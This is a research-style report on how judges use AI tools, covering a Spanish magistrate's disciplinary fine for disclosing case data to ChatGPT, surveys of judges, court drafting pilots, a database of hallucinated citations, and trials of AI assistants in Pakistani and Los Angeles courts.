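When an appeal court annuls a ruling, the consequences fall mostly on the parties and may not affect the judge who signed it. Punishing the judge requires separate disciplinary proceedings. In the best-documented proceedings over AI use, a judge in Spain received a €1,000 fine in 2026 for disclosing case data.

### The Spanish fine

A magistrate on a Spanish provincial court uploaded a case file to ChatGPT and used it to draft a judgment. He then presented the draft to the other judges on the panel as his own legal analysis, according to The Portugal Post's *European Courts Draw Hard Line* (2026), citing the Spanish daily El Español. He forgot to delete his queries and ChatGPT's replies from the final text.

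The case went to the disciplinary commission of the General Council of the Judiciary, the body that wrote Instruction 2/2026. The commission heard two opposing proposals:

- Ricardo Gonzalo Conde, the official who brings disciplinary charges against judges, wanted a 15-day suspension and a €501 fine. He argued that the magistrate had evaded his duty to judge and had presented a judgment that only appeared to be reasoned, as apd.cat's *The CGPJ opens proceedings against a judge who used ChatGPT* (2026) reported.
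- The Public Prosecutor's Office saw no disciplinary offence and asked the commission to close the case.

A majority of the commission fined the magistrate under Article 418.8 of the law on the judiciary, which makes it a serious offence for judges to reveal, outside official channels, facts or data they learned through their work. The majority rejected the heavier charge, finding that he had used ChatGPT "as aid and complement, but not as a substitute for judicial functions".

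The fine was therefore for disclosing case data. OECD's *Spanish Judge Fined for Using ChatGPT to Draft Judicial Sentence* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, adds that the magistrate failed to inform his colleagues. That seems to be part of what happened, but it isn't the offence in Article 418.8.

Zol FM's *CGPJ multa a juez por usar ChatGPT en una sentencia* reports that Gonzalo Conde proposed the suspension for a very serious offence, as well as the fine. The €501 fine was probably for the disclosure. If so, the commission dropped the more serious charge and roughly doubled the proposed fine for the less serious one.

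Press reports conflict on when the commission decided. The OECD's entry, dated April 27, 2026, records the fine, but apd.cat wrote on May 16 that the commission had yet to rule. The April date is more likely right. The May article describes the two proposals that the commission had before it when it imposed the fine, so it was probably based on older material. El Derecho's *Uso indebido de la IA en resoluciones judiciales y actos procesales* reproduces an October forum from a Spanish legal journal that also treated the case as closed.

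Oddly, the chosen offence covers a judge who uploads a file to ChatGPT and then checks every sentence of the draft, but not a judge who has the court's own secure software write the judgment and signs it without reading it.

The leftover queries could have shown whether the magistrate let the AI decide the appeal. "Who should win?" would suggest that he did, while "Write a judgment dismissing the appeal for these three reasons" would suggest that he had already decided. The press accounts do not quote the queries or explain why the majority believed he had made the decision himself.

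The fine was modest but not trivial by the council's standards. The council fined another magistrate €500 for delays after pending cases grew from 86 to 296, according to apd.cat's *Tarragona*. Three members of the commission dissented and wanted a fine of €2,000.

### Proceedings in other countries

Portugal's Superior Council of the Judiciary opened disciplinary proceedings against judges of the Lisbon Court of Appeal after defence lawyers complained about a ruling that contained invented statutes and case law. OECD's *Portuguese Judge Disciplined for Using AI to Draft Court Ruling* (2025) has a misleading title, because the entry records only that the council opened the case and that the judges allegedly used ChatGPT. The Portugal Post reported that the president of Portugal's Supreme Court later confirmed proceedings for "gross negligence". The council has also recommended that judges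 declare any use of AI in their written judgments.

The Esquel judge in Argentina may still face discipline, although the province's high court restored the conviction. The appeals chamber had referred his conduct to the high court, and *Copiar y pegar* (Giammalva Bonfigli, 2026) points out that the reversal did not cancel that referral. A breach of the province's AI rules does not by itself void a ruling, so discipline is the obvious way to enforce them. It would fall, however, to the same court that accepted the judge's reasons as his own.

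In Brazil, the National Council of Justice opened an inquiry in November 2023 into a federal judge whose ruling cited precedents that ChatGPT had invented. The judge called the false citations a mere mistake and blamed overwork.

Accounts of the orders withdrawn by U.S. Judges Neals and Wingate mention a senator's questions and, for Wingate, the loss of the case, but no misconduct proceedings. Anyone can file a misconduct complaint against a federal judge, but the chief judge who screens complaints can dismiss one that directly concerns the merits of a ruling, and most of the process is confidential. The lack of news is therefore only weak evidence that nobody complained. India's Supreme Court has called reliance on fake precedents misconduct, but in the two cases it decided in 2026, it dealt with the rulings without punishing the people who wrote them.

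These few proceedings show that a disciplinary body can act without a special law on AI, since Spain used a general rule on disclosure. They provide little evidence of how often judges misuse AI, or of whether the judges who were caught behaved worse than others, because every case was discovered through leftover chatbot text or nonexistent law. It is too early to tell whether the Spanish fine deters anyone, and a judge could respond to it by deleting the queries.

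### Five possible faults

News reports tend to describe all of this as "using ChatGPT", which covers at least five different faults.

| Fault | What has happened to judges | What it takes to prove it |
|---|---|---|
| **Using a tool** | No reported penalty for this alone | An admission, a log or leftover text |
| **Breaching confidentiality** | €1,000 fine in Spain | The queries or the uploaded files |
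| **Failing to verify** | Proceedings in Portugal, an inquiry in Brazil | A false citation or fact in the ruling |
| **Hiding the use** | Reported in Spain, but not the basis of the fine | Proof of use, and a rule that required disclosure |
| **Delegating judgment** | Charged in Spain and rejected | Evidence of what the judge thought before reading the draft |

Of the five, breaching confidentiality is the easiest to establish once the queries are available, because they show what the judge disclosed. Establishing it does not require deciding whether the ruling was right or how the judge reached it, which may be why a divided commission could agree on it.

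A judge's failure to verify an AI draft is easy to prove if the ruling cites a case that doesn't exist, but much harder to prove if the draft happened to be accurate.

It is hard to discipline judges for hiding their use of AI where they have no duty to disclose it. In Brazil, mentioning AI in a ruling is optional, and only 5.5% of judges do so systematically, according to council data reported in *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna* (Motta, 2026). The Spanish magistrate's silence was more serious because judges on a panel share responsibility for the judgment, and his colleagues believed they were discussing his analysis. They might have checked the draft more carefully if they had known where it came from.

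Delegating judgment is the gravest of the five and the hardest to prove, partly because a judge can do it without noticing and then honestly deny it. Andrés Montalbán Losada, an administrative judge in Murcia, is less worried about a machine issuing judgments than about a judge who keeps signing them while software selects the sources and ranks the arguments (Montalbán Losada, Piñeiro Vilas and Serrano, 2026, in *Boletín Inteligencia Artificial*, a bulletin from a Spanish judges' association).

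Giammalva Bonfigli argues that it matters less who wrote the text than whether anyone can verify that the judge examined the draft critically, since clerks have long drafted rulings that judges sign. One sign he lists is whether the judge can explain the reasoning aloud when questioned. Disciplinary bodies are better placed to use this test than appeal courts, which normally have only the written reasons and the case file. But a judge could pass by studying the draft after signing it, and a judge who decided honestly two years earlier might have forgotten the details.

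### Independence and equal treatment

One argument against disciplining judges is that it threatens their independence. A judge who can lose salary or office over the reasoning in a ruling may start writing to please whoever decides on discipline. An appeal court can correct a bad ruling without putting the judge's salary or office at risk.

In July 2026, the same Spanish council proposed to sanction Judge Juan Carlos Peinado for disrespect after he suggested that the bodyguards of Begoña Gómez, a suspect in a politically charged investigation, could help her flee. The council split between progressives and conservatives, and its president broke the tie, according to Ara's *The CGPJ proposes to sanction Judge Peinado for distrusting Begoña Gómez's bodyguards* (2026). The case did not involve AI, but it gave critics a reason to worry. If a council that divides on political lines could also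 punish "delegated judgment", it could investigate how an unpopular judge had reached almost any decision.

Judicial independence has never meant complete immunity. In their work on Spanish judicial discipline, Ron Latas and Lousada Arochena note that lawyers have regarded liability as the logical counterpart of independence. In May 2025, Portugal's Supremo Tribunal de Justiça (2025) held unanimously that judges are not exempt from discipline for their judicial decisions.

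Sandra María Piñeiro Vilas, who also writes in the Spanish bulletin, thinks independence should include "cognitive independence", meaning that a judge can form a view, understand why software recommends something and depart from the recommendation. On this view, a judge who lets ChatGPT decide has already given up the independence that would protect the decision from scrutiny. That is persuasive once the facts are known, but a council would first have to find out how the judge had decided, and the defenders of independence fear that inquiry.

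The opposing argument is that lawyers already pay for unchecked AI text. Spanish courts can fine a party for bad faith in litigation by €180 to €6,000, up to a third of the amount in dispute, and must consider the circumstances and the harm, as the Tribunal Superior de Justicia de Navarra (2024) set out in an order. Recent penalties include:

- €1,800 in Galicia for an appeal with 24 fabricated citations, plus disciplinary proceedings (OECD's *Spanish Lawyer Fined for Submitting AI-Generated Legal Document with Fabricated Citations* (2026)).
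- €840 in the Canary Islands for a brief with more than 25 (OECD's *Spanish Lawyer Fined for Using AI-Generated Fake Legal Citations* (2026)).
- €420, also in the Canary Islands, for an appeal with 48, plus a referral to the bar association (La Voz de Lanzarote's *Lawyer who cited non-existent sentences made by Artificial Intelligence*).

Colombia's Supreme Court fined a lawyer 15 times the monthly minimum wage for false information in an AI-drafted filing and referred him for discipline, according to El Cronista's *Es oficial la Corte Suprema falló en contra de los empleados*.

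The Spanish magistrate's €1,000 fine is within the range of fines imposed on Spanish lawyers, but the lawyers were fined for false citations and he was fined for disclosing data, so the similar amounts do not show that Spain treats judges and lawyers alike. Press accounts do not mention false citations in his judgment. The *Shahid* divorce case in Georgia is a closer comparison. The appeals court fined the lawyer over the fake cases but did not penalize the trial judge who signed the order.

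Some reasons judges have given for punishing lawyers over AI errors apply at least as well to judges themselves. Linda Kevins, a New York trial judge, wrote that such errors waste the time and money of the other side and the court, and may harm judges whose names appear on invented opinions (AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*). A ruling with a false citation does the same harm and also has the force of law until it is overturned. The parties also cannot choose their judge, as they can their lawyer.

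The arguments from equal treatment and judicial independence conflict less than they seem to, because some faults have nothing to do with how a judge thinks. A disciplinary body can check whether a judge uploaded a confidential file or opened the cases cited in the ruling without asking why the judge believed one witness over another. Equal treatment with lawyers is a strong argument for punishing these failures, and independence is a weak defence. The case for discipline is weaker when a judge is accused of delegating judgment to AI, because lawyers don't decide cases and the charge is hard to prove, which makes it easy to abuse.

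Even a narrow approach to discipline has to address AI use by staff, such as the intern in New Jersey and the law clerk in Mississippi. Punishing only the person who used the AI would let judges avoid discipline by leaving the drafting to others, but it would be harsh to punish a judge whose staff secretly broke a clear ban. It seems fairer to consider what the judge did before signing, which Neals did not make clear in his letter to the Senate.

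## How many judges draft with AI

The best survey of judges' AI use covers US federal judges. More than 60% of those who replied had used an AI tool in their work, but only two of 110 said they used one to draft orders, opinions or other documents filed in cases. Disciplinary cases don't show how many judges draft rulings with AI.

### The Northwestern survey

*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports the survey, which Northwestern University researchers ran. One co-author is Xavier Rodriguez, the Texas judge who tested an AI tool on a voting-rights case. The team listed 1,738 active federal judges and drew a random sample of 502, with bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges in proportion to their numbers. In December 2025 it emailed them a five-minute questionnaire, and 112 (22.3%) replied. Bankruptcy judges had the highest response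 rate (33.7%), while only six appeals judges replied (11.8%).

The judges reported how often they used each of 12 named AI tools at work. 22.4% used at least one daily or weekly, 19.6% used at least one monthly but none more often, 19.6% used them only rarely, and 38.4% never used any. The most common tools were Westlaw's AI research features (38.4%) and ChatGPT (28.6%).

The next question, which 110 judges answered, asked what they used AI for. They could choose several tasks.

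| Task | Share of judges | Number of judges |
|---|---|---|
| Legal research | 30.0% | 33 |
| Reviewing documents | 15.5% | 17 |
| Drafting documents not filed in cases, such as letters and articles | 7.3% | 8 |
| Informing decisions | 4.5% | 5 |
| Editing documents filed in cases | 2.7% | 3 |
| Drafting documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions | 1.8% | 2 |
| Making decisions | 1.8% | 2 |
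| "I don't use AI in my work" | 50.9% | 56 |

Jaitley and colleagues also give a combined figure of 16.4% for drafting and editing, which includes letters, emails and articles. The figure equals the sum of the four separate shares, so it may count some judges twice. Quoting it as the share of judges who draft rulings with AI overstates the survey's result about ninefold.

Two judges are too few for a precise estimate. Even if the 110 judges were a perfect random sample, the true number among all 1,738 could be anywhere from about four to about 110.

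### What the survey could have missed

The judges who replied may differ from those who did not. Enthusiasts may have wanted to talk about AI, while others may have preferred to keep their use private. The share of AI users in the whole sample would be 14% if none of the 390 judges who ignored the survey used AI, and 91% if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but the paper's margin of error of about nine percentage points either way does not account for this possible bias.

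Judges also had a reason to be discreet about drafting with AI. The survey went out about six weeks after Judges Neals and Wingate explained their faulty orders to the Senate. Respondents were promised confidentiality, but the survey collected their email addresses. One wrote that they would have to think seriously about resigning if they published an opinion with hallucinated citations.

The share of judges who use AI depends even more on what counts as "use". Fifteen judges who reported using one of the named tools, including three who used one every week, then chose "I don't use AI in my work". The share of users is therefore 62% by the first question and 49% by the second. When the Washington Post covered the survey, the blogger Althouse (2026) wondered how the researchers had phrased the question and what share of judges had really used AI. The researchers deliberately left AI undefined,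 and one judge asked whether text prediction counted. Another used no AI tools but had a spouse who used them and passed on the research findings.

The figures for staff are even less reliable, because they come from the judges. For nearly every task, including legal research (39.8%), judges reported somewhat more AI use by others in their chambers than by themselves, but some said they did not know. Neals had banned generative AI before an intern used ChatGPT on the CorMedix case. If the survey had reached him that spring, he would presumably have answered that nobody in his chambers used it. Of the judges surveyed, 20.4% said they formally prohibited AI in chambers, and 24.1% had no official policy.

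The survey is also a year old. Several judges were still waiting for approved tools or training, so the figures have probably risen since.

Surveys of other judges do not fill the gap:

- The National Center for State Courts found that every judge it surveyed used generative AI, as Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* reported. But it had picked known early adopters, so the 100% reflects the selection. Its report is more useful for the tasks it describes, which for some judges include summarising long filings and drafting written work.
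- In England and Wales, 94% of salaried judges took part in the Judicial Attitude Survey, which nearly removes the doubt about who answers. *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) sums up their attitude to language models as open but cautious. An attitude does not show how many of them draft with AI.

### Before or after the decision

Judges who defend AI drafting often say they decide first and then let the software write. Judges in Shenzhen described this order to researchers, but few American judges report it. American judges most often reported using AI for research and document review, which normally come before a decision.

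Rodriguez told the Washington Post that his clerks might spend up to an hour on a chronology that AI produces instantly, and called the tool "just an extra set of eyes". Scott Schlegel, an appeals judge in Louisiana, uses AI to search case records and summarise testimony, and the results cite the record, according to ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI*. He accepts help with editing, formatting and citation checks, but insists in *Judges Using AI Wrongly Is Not Just a Problem* that AI should never supply the reasoning.

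Judges' comments in the Northwestern survey differ on how much of the reasoning AI should do. One judge lets clerks research with AI but does not allow it "to reason or write for us". A judge who was very concerned about AI could imagine using it to suggest other legal conclusions "after Chambers has arrived at an answer", which would test a decision rather than draft it. Another judge sometimes suggests using AI during brainstorming to get "a first cut at the answer". The software's answer then comes before the judge's own, even if the judge writes every word of the ruling.

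A rule requiring judges to decide before asking for a draft would therefore not cover most of the AI use that American judges admit to. Summaries also carry risk, and one respondent had heard from a colleague whose AI summary of a transcript included a witness who never testified.

All of these accounts come from the judges. A judge who lets a chatbot decide who wins a case has good reason not to say so, although two of the 110 did tick "make decisions". They were not asked what kind of decisions they meant.

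### The Los Angeles drafting tool

Some courts now supply drafting software themselves. In February 2026 the Los Angeles County Superior Court began a pilot with Learned Hand, a company whose product combines language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The contract is worth about $314,000. The fullest account is an investigation by the news organisation CalMatters, which LAist republished as *California judges are testing a new AI clerk*.

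Six civil judges and their research attorneys have access to the tool. David Slayton, the court's executive officer, says they mainly use it to do research, summarise motions and help draft tentative rulings. A tentative ruling is a provisional decision that a California judge may release before a hearing so the lawyers know what they have to argue against.

Learned Hand's tool takes in the parties' filings, which can run to hundreds of pages, and samples of the judge's writing, according to KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026), a summary of a Los Angeles Times report. The samples presumably help the draft sound like the judge. The tool returns summaries, research and draft text. Learned Hand says that all of the output links to sources in the case file and that the software checks its work several times. The company has not published its accuracy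 tests. The court describes the tool as assisting the judge and the research attorney, so they have to edit the draft.

It is unclear whether any litigant has received a ruling drafted this way. A court spokesperson told CalMatters that testing uses only motions that judges have already decided, and that the court is months or years from adopting such a tool. But Slayton's description sounds more like everyday use, and the contract permits tests on live cases. The court would not say whether the parties know about the tests.

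The parties might not find out later that a judge used AI, because the court's policy requires disclosure only when generative AI wrote a document entirely. A judge who rewrote one paragraph of a generated ruling could argue that the duty did not apply. Tentative rulings give the losing side a chance to object before the decision is final, as the city had in *Anderson*, but nondisclosure weakens this safeguard. A lawyer who knew that software had summarised the briefs would look harder for missing arguments.

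The contract also covers criminal cases, including motions to exclude evidence and requests for relief after conviction. At a luncheon in March, two senior judges told colleagues that the tool could one day produce tentative decisions on claims that racial bias tainted a conviction or sentence. One judge who attended feared that courts would "get stuck to that initial analysis". Slayton and the company's founder deny any plan to use the tool for these claims, though the court confirms that the contract permits this use.

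### Counts of court software

Riverside County, also in Southern California, pays Learned Hand $10,000 for a smaller test. Seven attorneys have access, mostly to write research memos for judges, and the court says they do not use it for tentative rulings. Of the 51 California superior courts that had answered CalMatters' records requests, roughly a dozen said they used AI tools from LexisNexis, Thomson Reuters or Microsoft. Los Angeles has a separate assistant for default judgments.

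*Mapeamento de IA no Poder Judiciário* (2025), a survey by Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ), gives starting years for 157 AI projects in the country's courts, 128 of which began in 2024 or 2025. It classes 82 projects as generative AI, a category that covers texts, summaries and draft rulings. The Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ) lists 176 digital tools for courts, mainly in Europe. It added 51 of them in 2025 and notes that courts are increasingly using language models for research and drafting.

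These counts show that courts are investing in the technology, but a single project may serve a few judges or thousands. *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making* reports that Shenzhen's system, which would count as one project, covers almost all of the city's civil and commercial cases. Usage logs, such as those from a trial in Pakistan, are better evidence of whether and how judges use a tool.

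### Judges in the database of AI errors

News stories about AI in court often cite *AI Hallucination Cases*, Damien Charlotin's online database of decisions that deal with hallucinated material. Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, includes a decision if the court found or implied that a party had relied on such material. He makes exceptions for some rulings in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Many entries credit the reader who sent in the case.

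The list has grown from 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), to 2,184 by October 10, 2026. Some of that growth must come from more people looking for fake citations and reporting them.

Very few entries concern judges. Vaquill, a legal data company, downloaded the database in October and counted 1,492 American entries. Of these, 885 named people without lawyers and 587 named lawyers. About 20 named neither, and these include experts and prosecutors as well as judges. Some judges may be missing from those 20, because an entry can name both a lawyer and a judge. Among the 50 newest entries worldwide on May 8, 2026, Charlotin named a judge in two and an arbitrator in one. None of the 50 newest in late January named a judge.

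The label does not always mean that the judge used AI. One of the two May entries is *Payne*, the Georgia murder case in which a prosecutor used AI to draft the order that the judge signed. The other is *Pooja Ramesh Singh*, the Indian insolvency case, which Charlotin had marked at the time as alleged AI use. The arbitrator's case is from Quebec, where a court annulled an award in April because the award relied on four nonexistent cases and a nonexistent scholarly work.

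The database is not good evidence that judges are more careful than lawyers, because a judge's order has fewer hostile readers than a lawyer's brief. A brief goes to an opponent who wants to discredit it and to a judge who has to rule on it. Even so, one judge in the Northwestern survey, who has 3,500 to 5,500 cases at a time, doubted being able to spot fake citations unless the other side pointed them out. For an error in a judge's order to enter the database, somebody usually has to notice it, another court has to write about it, and Charlotin has to hear of that court's decision.

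Charlotin's database generally covers court decisions that discuss hallucinations, so it can miss a judge's own error. Nothing Neals put on the docket in CorMedix mentioned AI. If a senator had not asked questions, the database would have had nothing to record unless Charlotin had made one of his exceptions.

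## Trials of AI assistants in court work

In 2024 and 2025, researchers gave an AI assistant to more than 1,300 Pakistani trial judges and logged what they typed into it. The average judge asked the tool to decide, reason or write with little guidance in almost a fifth of conversations. Judges have been less candid about such use in surveys. In a smaller trial in Los Angeles, law students checked debt cases with and without AI, and researchers marked their answers against a key.

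### JudgeGPT and its training

*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports the trial in Pakistan. The researchers built a chatbot called JudgeGPT with the Federal Judicial Academy, which trains the country's judges. Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, and the judges in the trial each decided about 115 cases a month.

JudgeGPT uses retrieval-augmented generation. For each question, it searches 128,292 court opinions and 943 statutes by keyword and gives a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family the ten best-matching passages, each several hundred words long. The model also receives a hidden instruction to "only cite cases given to you", and its answers have footnotes that open the passages.

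A keyword search can miss a precedent that makes the same point in different words. The footnotes let a judge check the answer quickly, but the judge can skip them.

Most of the judges also took a course on using JudgeGPT, with six 90-minute evening lectures on Zoom over three weeks. The lecturers recommended the tool for improving and summarising text. They warned against asking it open-ended legal questions, where hallucinations are more likely, and told judges to check its answers against the sources. The other judges took a general course on technology and law.

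Mehmood and colleagues describe three randomised arms of 1,197, 180 and 182 judges. Their design document, registered in October 2024 and also titled *Courts of Tomorrow* (2024), shows that they randomised twice because hundreds more judges signed up after the trial had begun.

| Judges | Signed up | Started | Received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 487 | Early | March 2024 | JudgeGPT and training in its use |
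| 492 | Early | September 2024 | The same |
| 218 | Late | February 2025 | The same |
| 180 | Late | February 2025 | JudgeGPT and the general course |
| 182 | Late | February 2025 | The general course only |

Only the 218 trained judges who signed up late were randomised against the two smaller arms. The other 979 had signed up earlier and were probably keener on technology, since they reported using online legal resources more often. Comparisons that pool all 1,197 trained judges therefore partly compare early volunteers with late ones.

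### How much the judges used it

Forty weeks after getting access to the tool, trained judges had logged in nearly 60 times on average and sent more than 200 prompts. Judges who had access but no training had logged in about 20 times and sent fewer than 50. The training included five assignments that required AI, which explains part of the gap, but the gap kept widening long after the course ended.

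In the follow-up survey, 55% of the control judges, who had no access to JudgeGPT, said they used generative AI in their judicial work at least once or twice a week. The trial therefore compares JudgeGPT with whatever chatbots judges had found on their own, not with work done without AI.

The share of frequent users was 13 percentage points higher among trained judges than in the control arm. When Mehmood and colleagues counted only the 218 judges trained late, the difference fell to about 8 points, compared with 7 points for judges who had the tool but no training. Neither figure is clearly different from zero in a group that small. Training probably made judges use JudgeGPT more, but the evidence that it made them use AI more overall is weak.

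Use of JudgeGPT also fell. In March 2025, 692 people logged in at least once, but in May 2026 only 234 of 1,531 account holders did. Some users may have moved to newer public chatbots, since much stronger models have replaced GPT-4.

### What the judges asked for

The researchers had a language model sort the conversations by what the judge wanted. The shares below are averages across 805 judges.

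| What the judge wanted | Share of conversations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the law | 54.8% | Precedents for dismissing an injunction application |
| A decision, reasons or a ruling, with little guidance | 18.1% | Whether an accused smuggler should get bail |
| Text that carries out the judge's own decision | 17.2% | Simplifying a judgment for the parties |
| Feedback on the judge's draft or reasoning | 3.8% | Finding weaknesses in a draft |
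| Unclear | 1.5% | |

Mehmood and colleagues call the second category "substantive AI delegation". Users had held about 135,000 conversations with JudgeGPT by May 2026, so roughly 24,000 were of this kind if the average holds throughout. In a separate classification by task, 7.8% of conversations were requests for the outcome of a particular case. One judge described a lawsuit between two brothers over a family business and asked, "what should be the fate of case?"

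A judge who then signed JudgeGPT's answer was delegating judgment, but the logs do not record what judges did with the answers. The model that sorted the conversations had only the judges' prompts, without JudgeGPT's replies, and nobody matched the conversations to rulings. Some of the requests may have been homework, or a judge's way of testing a view already formed.

The 18.1% could also be too low, because a judge's abstract question about the law may still be the one that decides the case. For example, the Cartagena judge's question about whether autistic children are exempt from therapy fees would probably have counted as a request for information.

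Training led judges to request more editing and summarising and ask fewer open-ended legal questions. It also made them more likely to make the decision themselves and have JudgeGPT carry it out. *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026), a news article on the trial, adds that training lowered the share of inappropriate delegation. The paper's text gives no figure for the drop. Trained judges with accounts outnumbered untrained ones by about six to one, so the 18.1% mostly describes judges who had taken the course, and training can't have eliminated inappropriate delegation.

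### The 6.3% gain in resolved cases

The trial's best-known result is that districts with a larger share of trained judges resolved more cases. Because Pakistan publishes court output by district, not by judge, Mehmood and colleagues compared the share of each district's judges who were in the first batch of 487 with the change in the district's output in 2024. In a district with median exposure, where about 20% of the judges were in that batch, the estimated gain was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3% of an average district's output.

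The court figures stop at the end of 2024, so this result does not include the untrained and control arms, which started in February 2025. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* reports that most of the gains disappear without training. The trial supports this claim for gains in use of the tool, but it has no figures on cases resolved by untrained judges.

The size of the gain is doubtful, partly because early access to JudgeGPT was assigned at random among volunteers, but the number of volunteers in each district was not random. A district with many volunteers may have had an energetic chief judge or a new computer system, which could have sped up its work. The researchers found no significant differences between more and less exposed districts beforehand, but they did not adjust for the number of volunteers.

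The gain is also large relative to how much the assistant was used. In an average district with 20 judges, four trained judges would account for the 1,848 extra cases, or about 38 a month each, an increase of a third. Yet between April and August 2024, when only the first batch had access, each account averaged about eight conversations a month. Each conversation would therefore have to account for four to five extra resolved cases. That is possible if judges reused one template for many routine orders, but the paper doesn't show that they did.

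A problem in the data could also have inflated the estimate. The paper's summary statistics list a district where the share of trained judges was 48, although a share cannot exceed 1. This may be an error in the table, but if such values went into the calculation, a few districts could account for much of the result. The gain remained positive both when the researchers left out one region at a time and when they replaced the share with the logarithm of the number of trained judges. In the logarithm version with all the controls, it fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

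The researchers also had not clearly committed to this outcome in advance. In November 2024, they removed "case disposal rates" from the outcomes listed in their summary on the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their trial plans. JudgeGPT may well have helped courts resolve more cases, but the 6.3% figure is a rough estimate.

The claim that each dollar spent on JudgeGPT saves $38.50 is even rougher, because it assumes that eight judges with the tool could do the work of ten without it and leaves out the labour of building and running the system.

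Trained judges reported about the same hours of legal research as the control group. Mehmood and colleagues take this as evidence that the gain did not come from overwork. But if judges resolved a third more cases in the same hours, they spent about a quarter less time on each case. The trial cannot show whether they saved that time on typing or on checking.

### Appeals, writing quality and citations

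The researchers also looked at appeals, because faster rulings could be worse ones. Appeals averaged about 19 per 1,000 resolved cases, and the rate fell by less than 1% in districts with median exposure. That is mildly reassuring, but appeals are a weak sign of error. The losing party has to notice the mistake and be able to pay for an appeal, and a fluent ruling may persuade someone with a good case to give up. The figures also cover only appeals within the district courts and leave out the results. Rulings from higher courts may take years.

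To assess writing quality, the researchers collected about 4,000 judgments judges had submitted through the courses. An OpenAI model compared judgments each judge had written before and after the course, without labels showing which was which. It rated the later one better in 59% of pairs from trained judges and 42% from the control group. This comparison covers only 259 judges, who presumably chose what to submit, and one of the paper's significance tests could not rule out chance.

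Two Pakistani lawyers graded 90 of the pairs to check the model's grading. Leaving out ties, they agreed with the model 70.6% of the time and with each other 73.0% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The model is therefore about as good a grader as another lawyer, but lawyers often disagree about which of two judgments is better. The model may also be biased towards prose that a related model has polished. An appendix to the paper includes a warning that AI without training may reduce the quality of opinions, but the results do not show this, as the estimate for untrained judges is positive and very uncertain.

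The model and the lawyers compared the text of the judgments on clarity, presentation of facts and legal reasoning. A judgment that misstates the evidence in good prose could score well on all three. John Zeleznikow, a researcher on AI and law, accepts in *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* that the judges dealt with more cases more quickly, but says it is less clear that the quality of justice improved.

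The paper also does not report any check of whether the citations in the judgments were real. The trial's registration describes the system as protected against hallucination and false citations, but retrieval only reduces that risk. One of the paper's measures counts a judgment's references to statutes and precedents as "legal arguments", so an invented precedent would raise the score.

The researchers had most of what they needed to check for false citations, including thousands of judgments and a searchable collection of Pakistani case law. The false-citation rate in each arm of the trial would be a better measure of JudgeGPT's safety than the appeal rate.

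### An audit of judgments made without AI

In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) checked court decisions in Los Angeles against the case files. They studied lawsuits by debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts and try to collect them. Defendants respond in only 6% of the debt collection cases filed in the Los Angeles County Superior Court. When a defendant does not respond, the plaintiff can ask for a default judgment, a win without a contest. California law still requires the plaintiff to prove certain facts, such as that it owns the debt and sued in time.

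Court staff check those facts. They receive up to 30,000 requests a year and spend about four minutes on each, although the average file has 55 pages and there are more than a dozen requirements.

The researchers audited 188 cases from 2023 and 2024 in which the court had granted judgment. Three law students independently reviewed each file, following guidelines that legal academics had written with court staff. The researchers treated the majority view on each requirement as the correct answer. The last column of the table applies the audit's percentages to 30,000 requests.

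| Defect | Share of judgments | Implied number a year |
|---|---|---|
| Should have barred judgment, such as an expired time limit | 4% | 1,200 |
| Should have reduced the amount | 10% | 3,000 |
| Needed correction before judgment | 32% | 9,600 |

About 1,200 people a year may therefore lose a case that the court should have rejected, with no AI involved. This estimate is rough because it uses the court's busiest pace and the 4% rate comes from only seven or eight of 188 cases. Allowing for sampling error alone, the true rate could be between about 2% and 8%, or 600 to 2,400 judgments a year. Some of those defendants may also have owed the money, since the audit tested only whether the plaintiff had proved its claim.

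The projection assumes that the court grants nearly every request, and the evidence supports this. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court rejected none, though six had defects that should have barred judgment. The reviews had the same result as rubber-stamping, even if the staff were as careful as they could be in four minutes.

Any comparison of AI with human review should take this error rate into account. More time per request would also help. At four minutes each, 30,000 requests take 2,000 hours, roughly one employee's working year. The students spent 14 minutes on a case. At that pace, reviewing every request once would take about 7,000 hours, or a year's work for around four employees, which the largest trial court in the United States might be able to afford.

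### Law students with and without the Default Assistant

The researchers worked with the court to build the Default Assistant, an AI tool that checks each file against seven legal requirements. For each requirement, the tool finds relevant pages, and a language model, GPT-4.1, picks out relevant quotations and tables. The software then looks for each quotation and table in the original file and discards any it cannot find. The model uses the rest to write a recommendation of "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with a short explanation and links to the highlighted pages.

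The JudgeGPT paper describes no comparable check. Searching the file for every quotation should catch nearly all invented ones, but it will not help if the model misreads a real quotation or overlooks the page that matters.

To test the tool, the researchers recruited 66 law students, trained them for 80 minutes and randomly chose half of the groups to see the AI's recommendations on their websites. Each student reviewed 12 real cases, with up to ten minutes for each. The table shows how often students reached the correct answer with and without the tool, and how often the tool did so by itself.

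| Requirement | Students alone | Students with the tool | Tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment and time limit | 78% | 88% | 87% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 94% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 89% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 93% | 92% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 98% | 96% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | 98% |
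| Request matches the original complaint | 90% | 91% | 93% |

On average, students with the tool were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster. Accuracy rose from about 88% to 94%, so they made roughly half as many mistakes. The tool helped most when students had to search many pages for one fact, such as a payment date.

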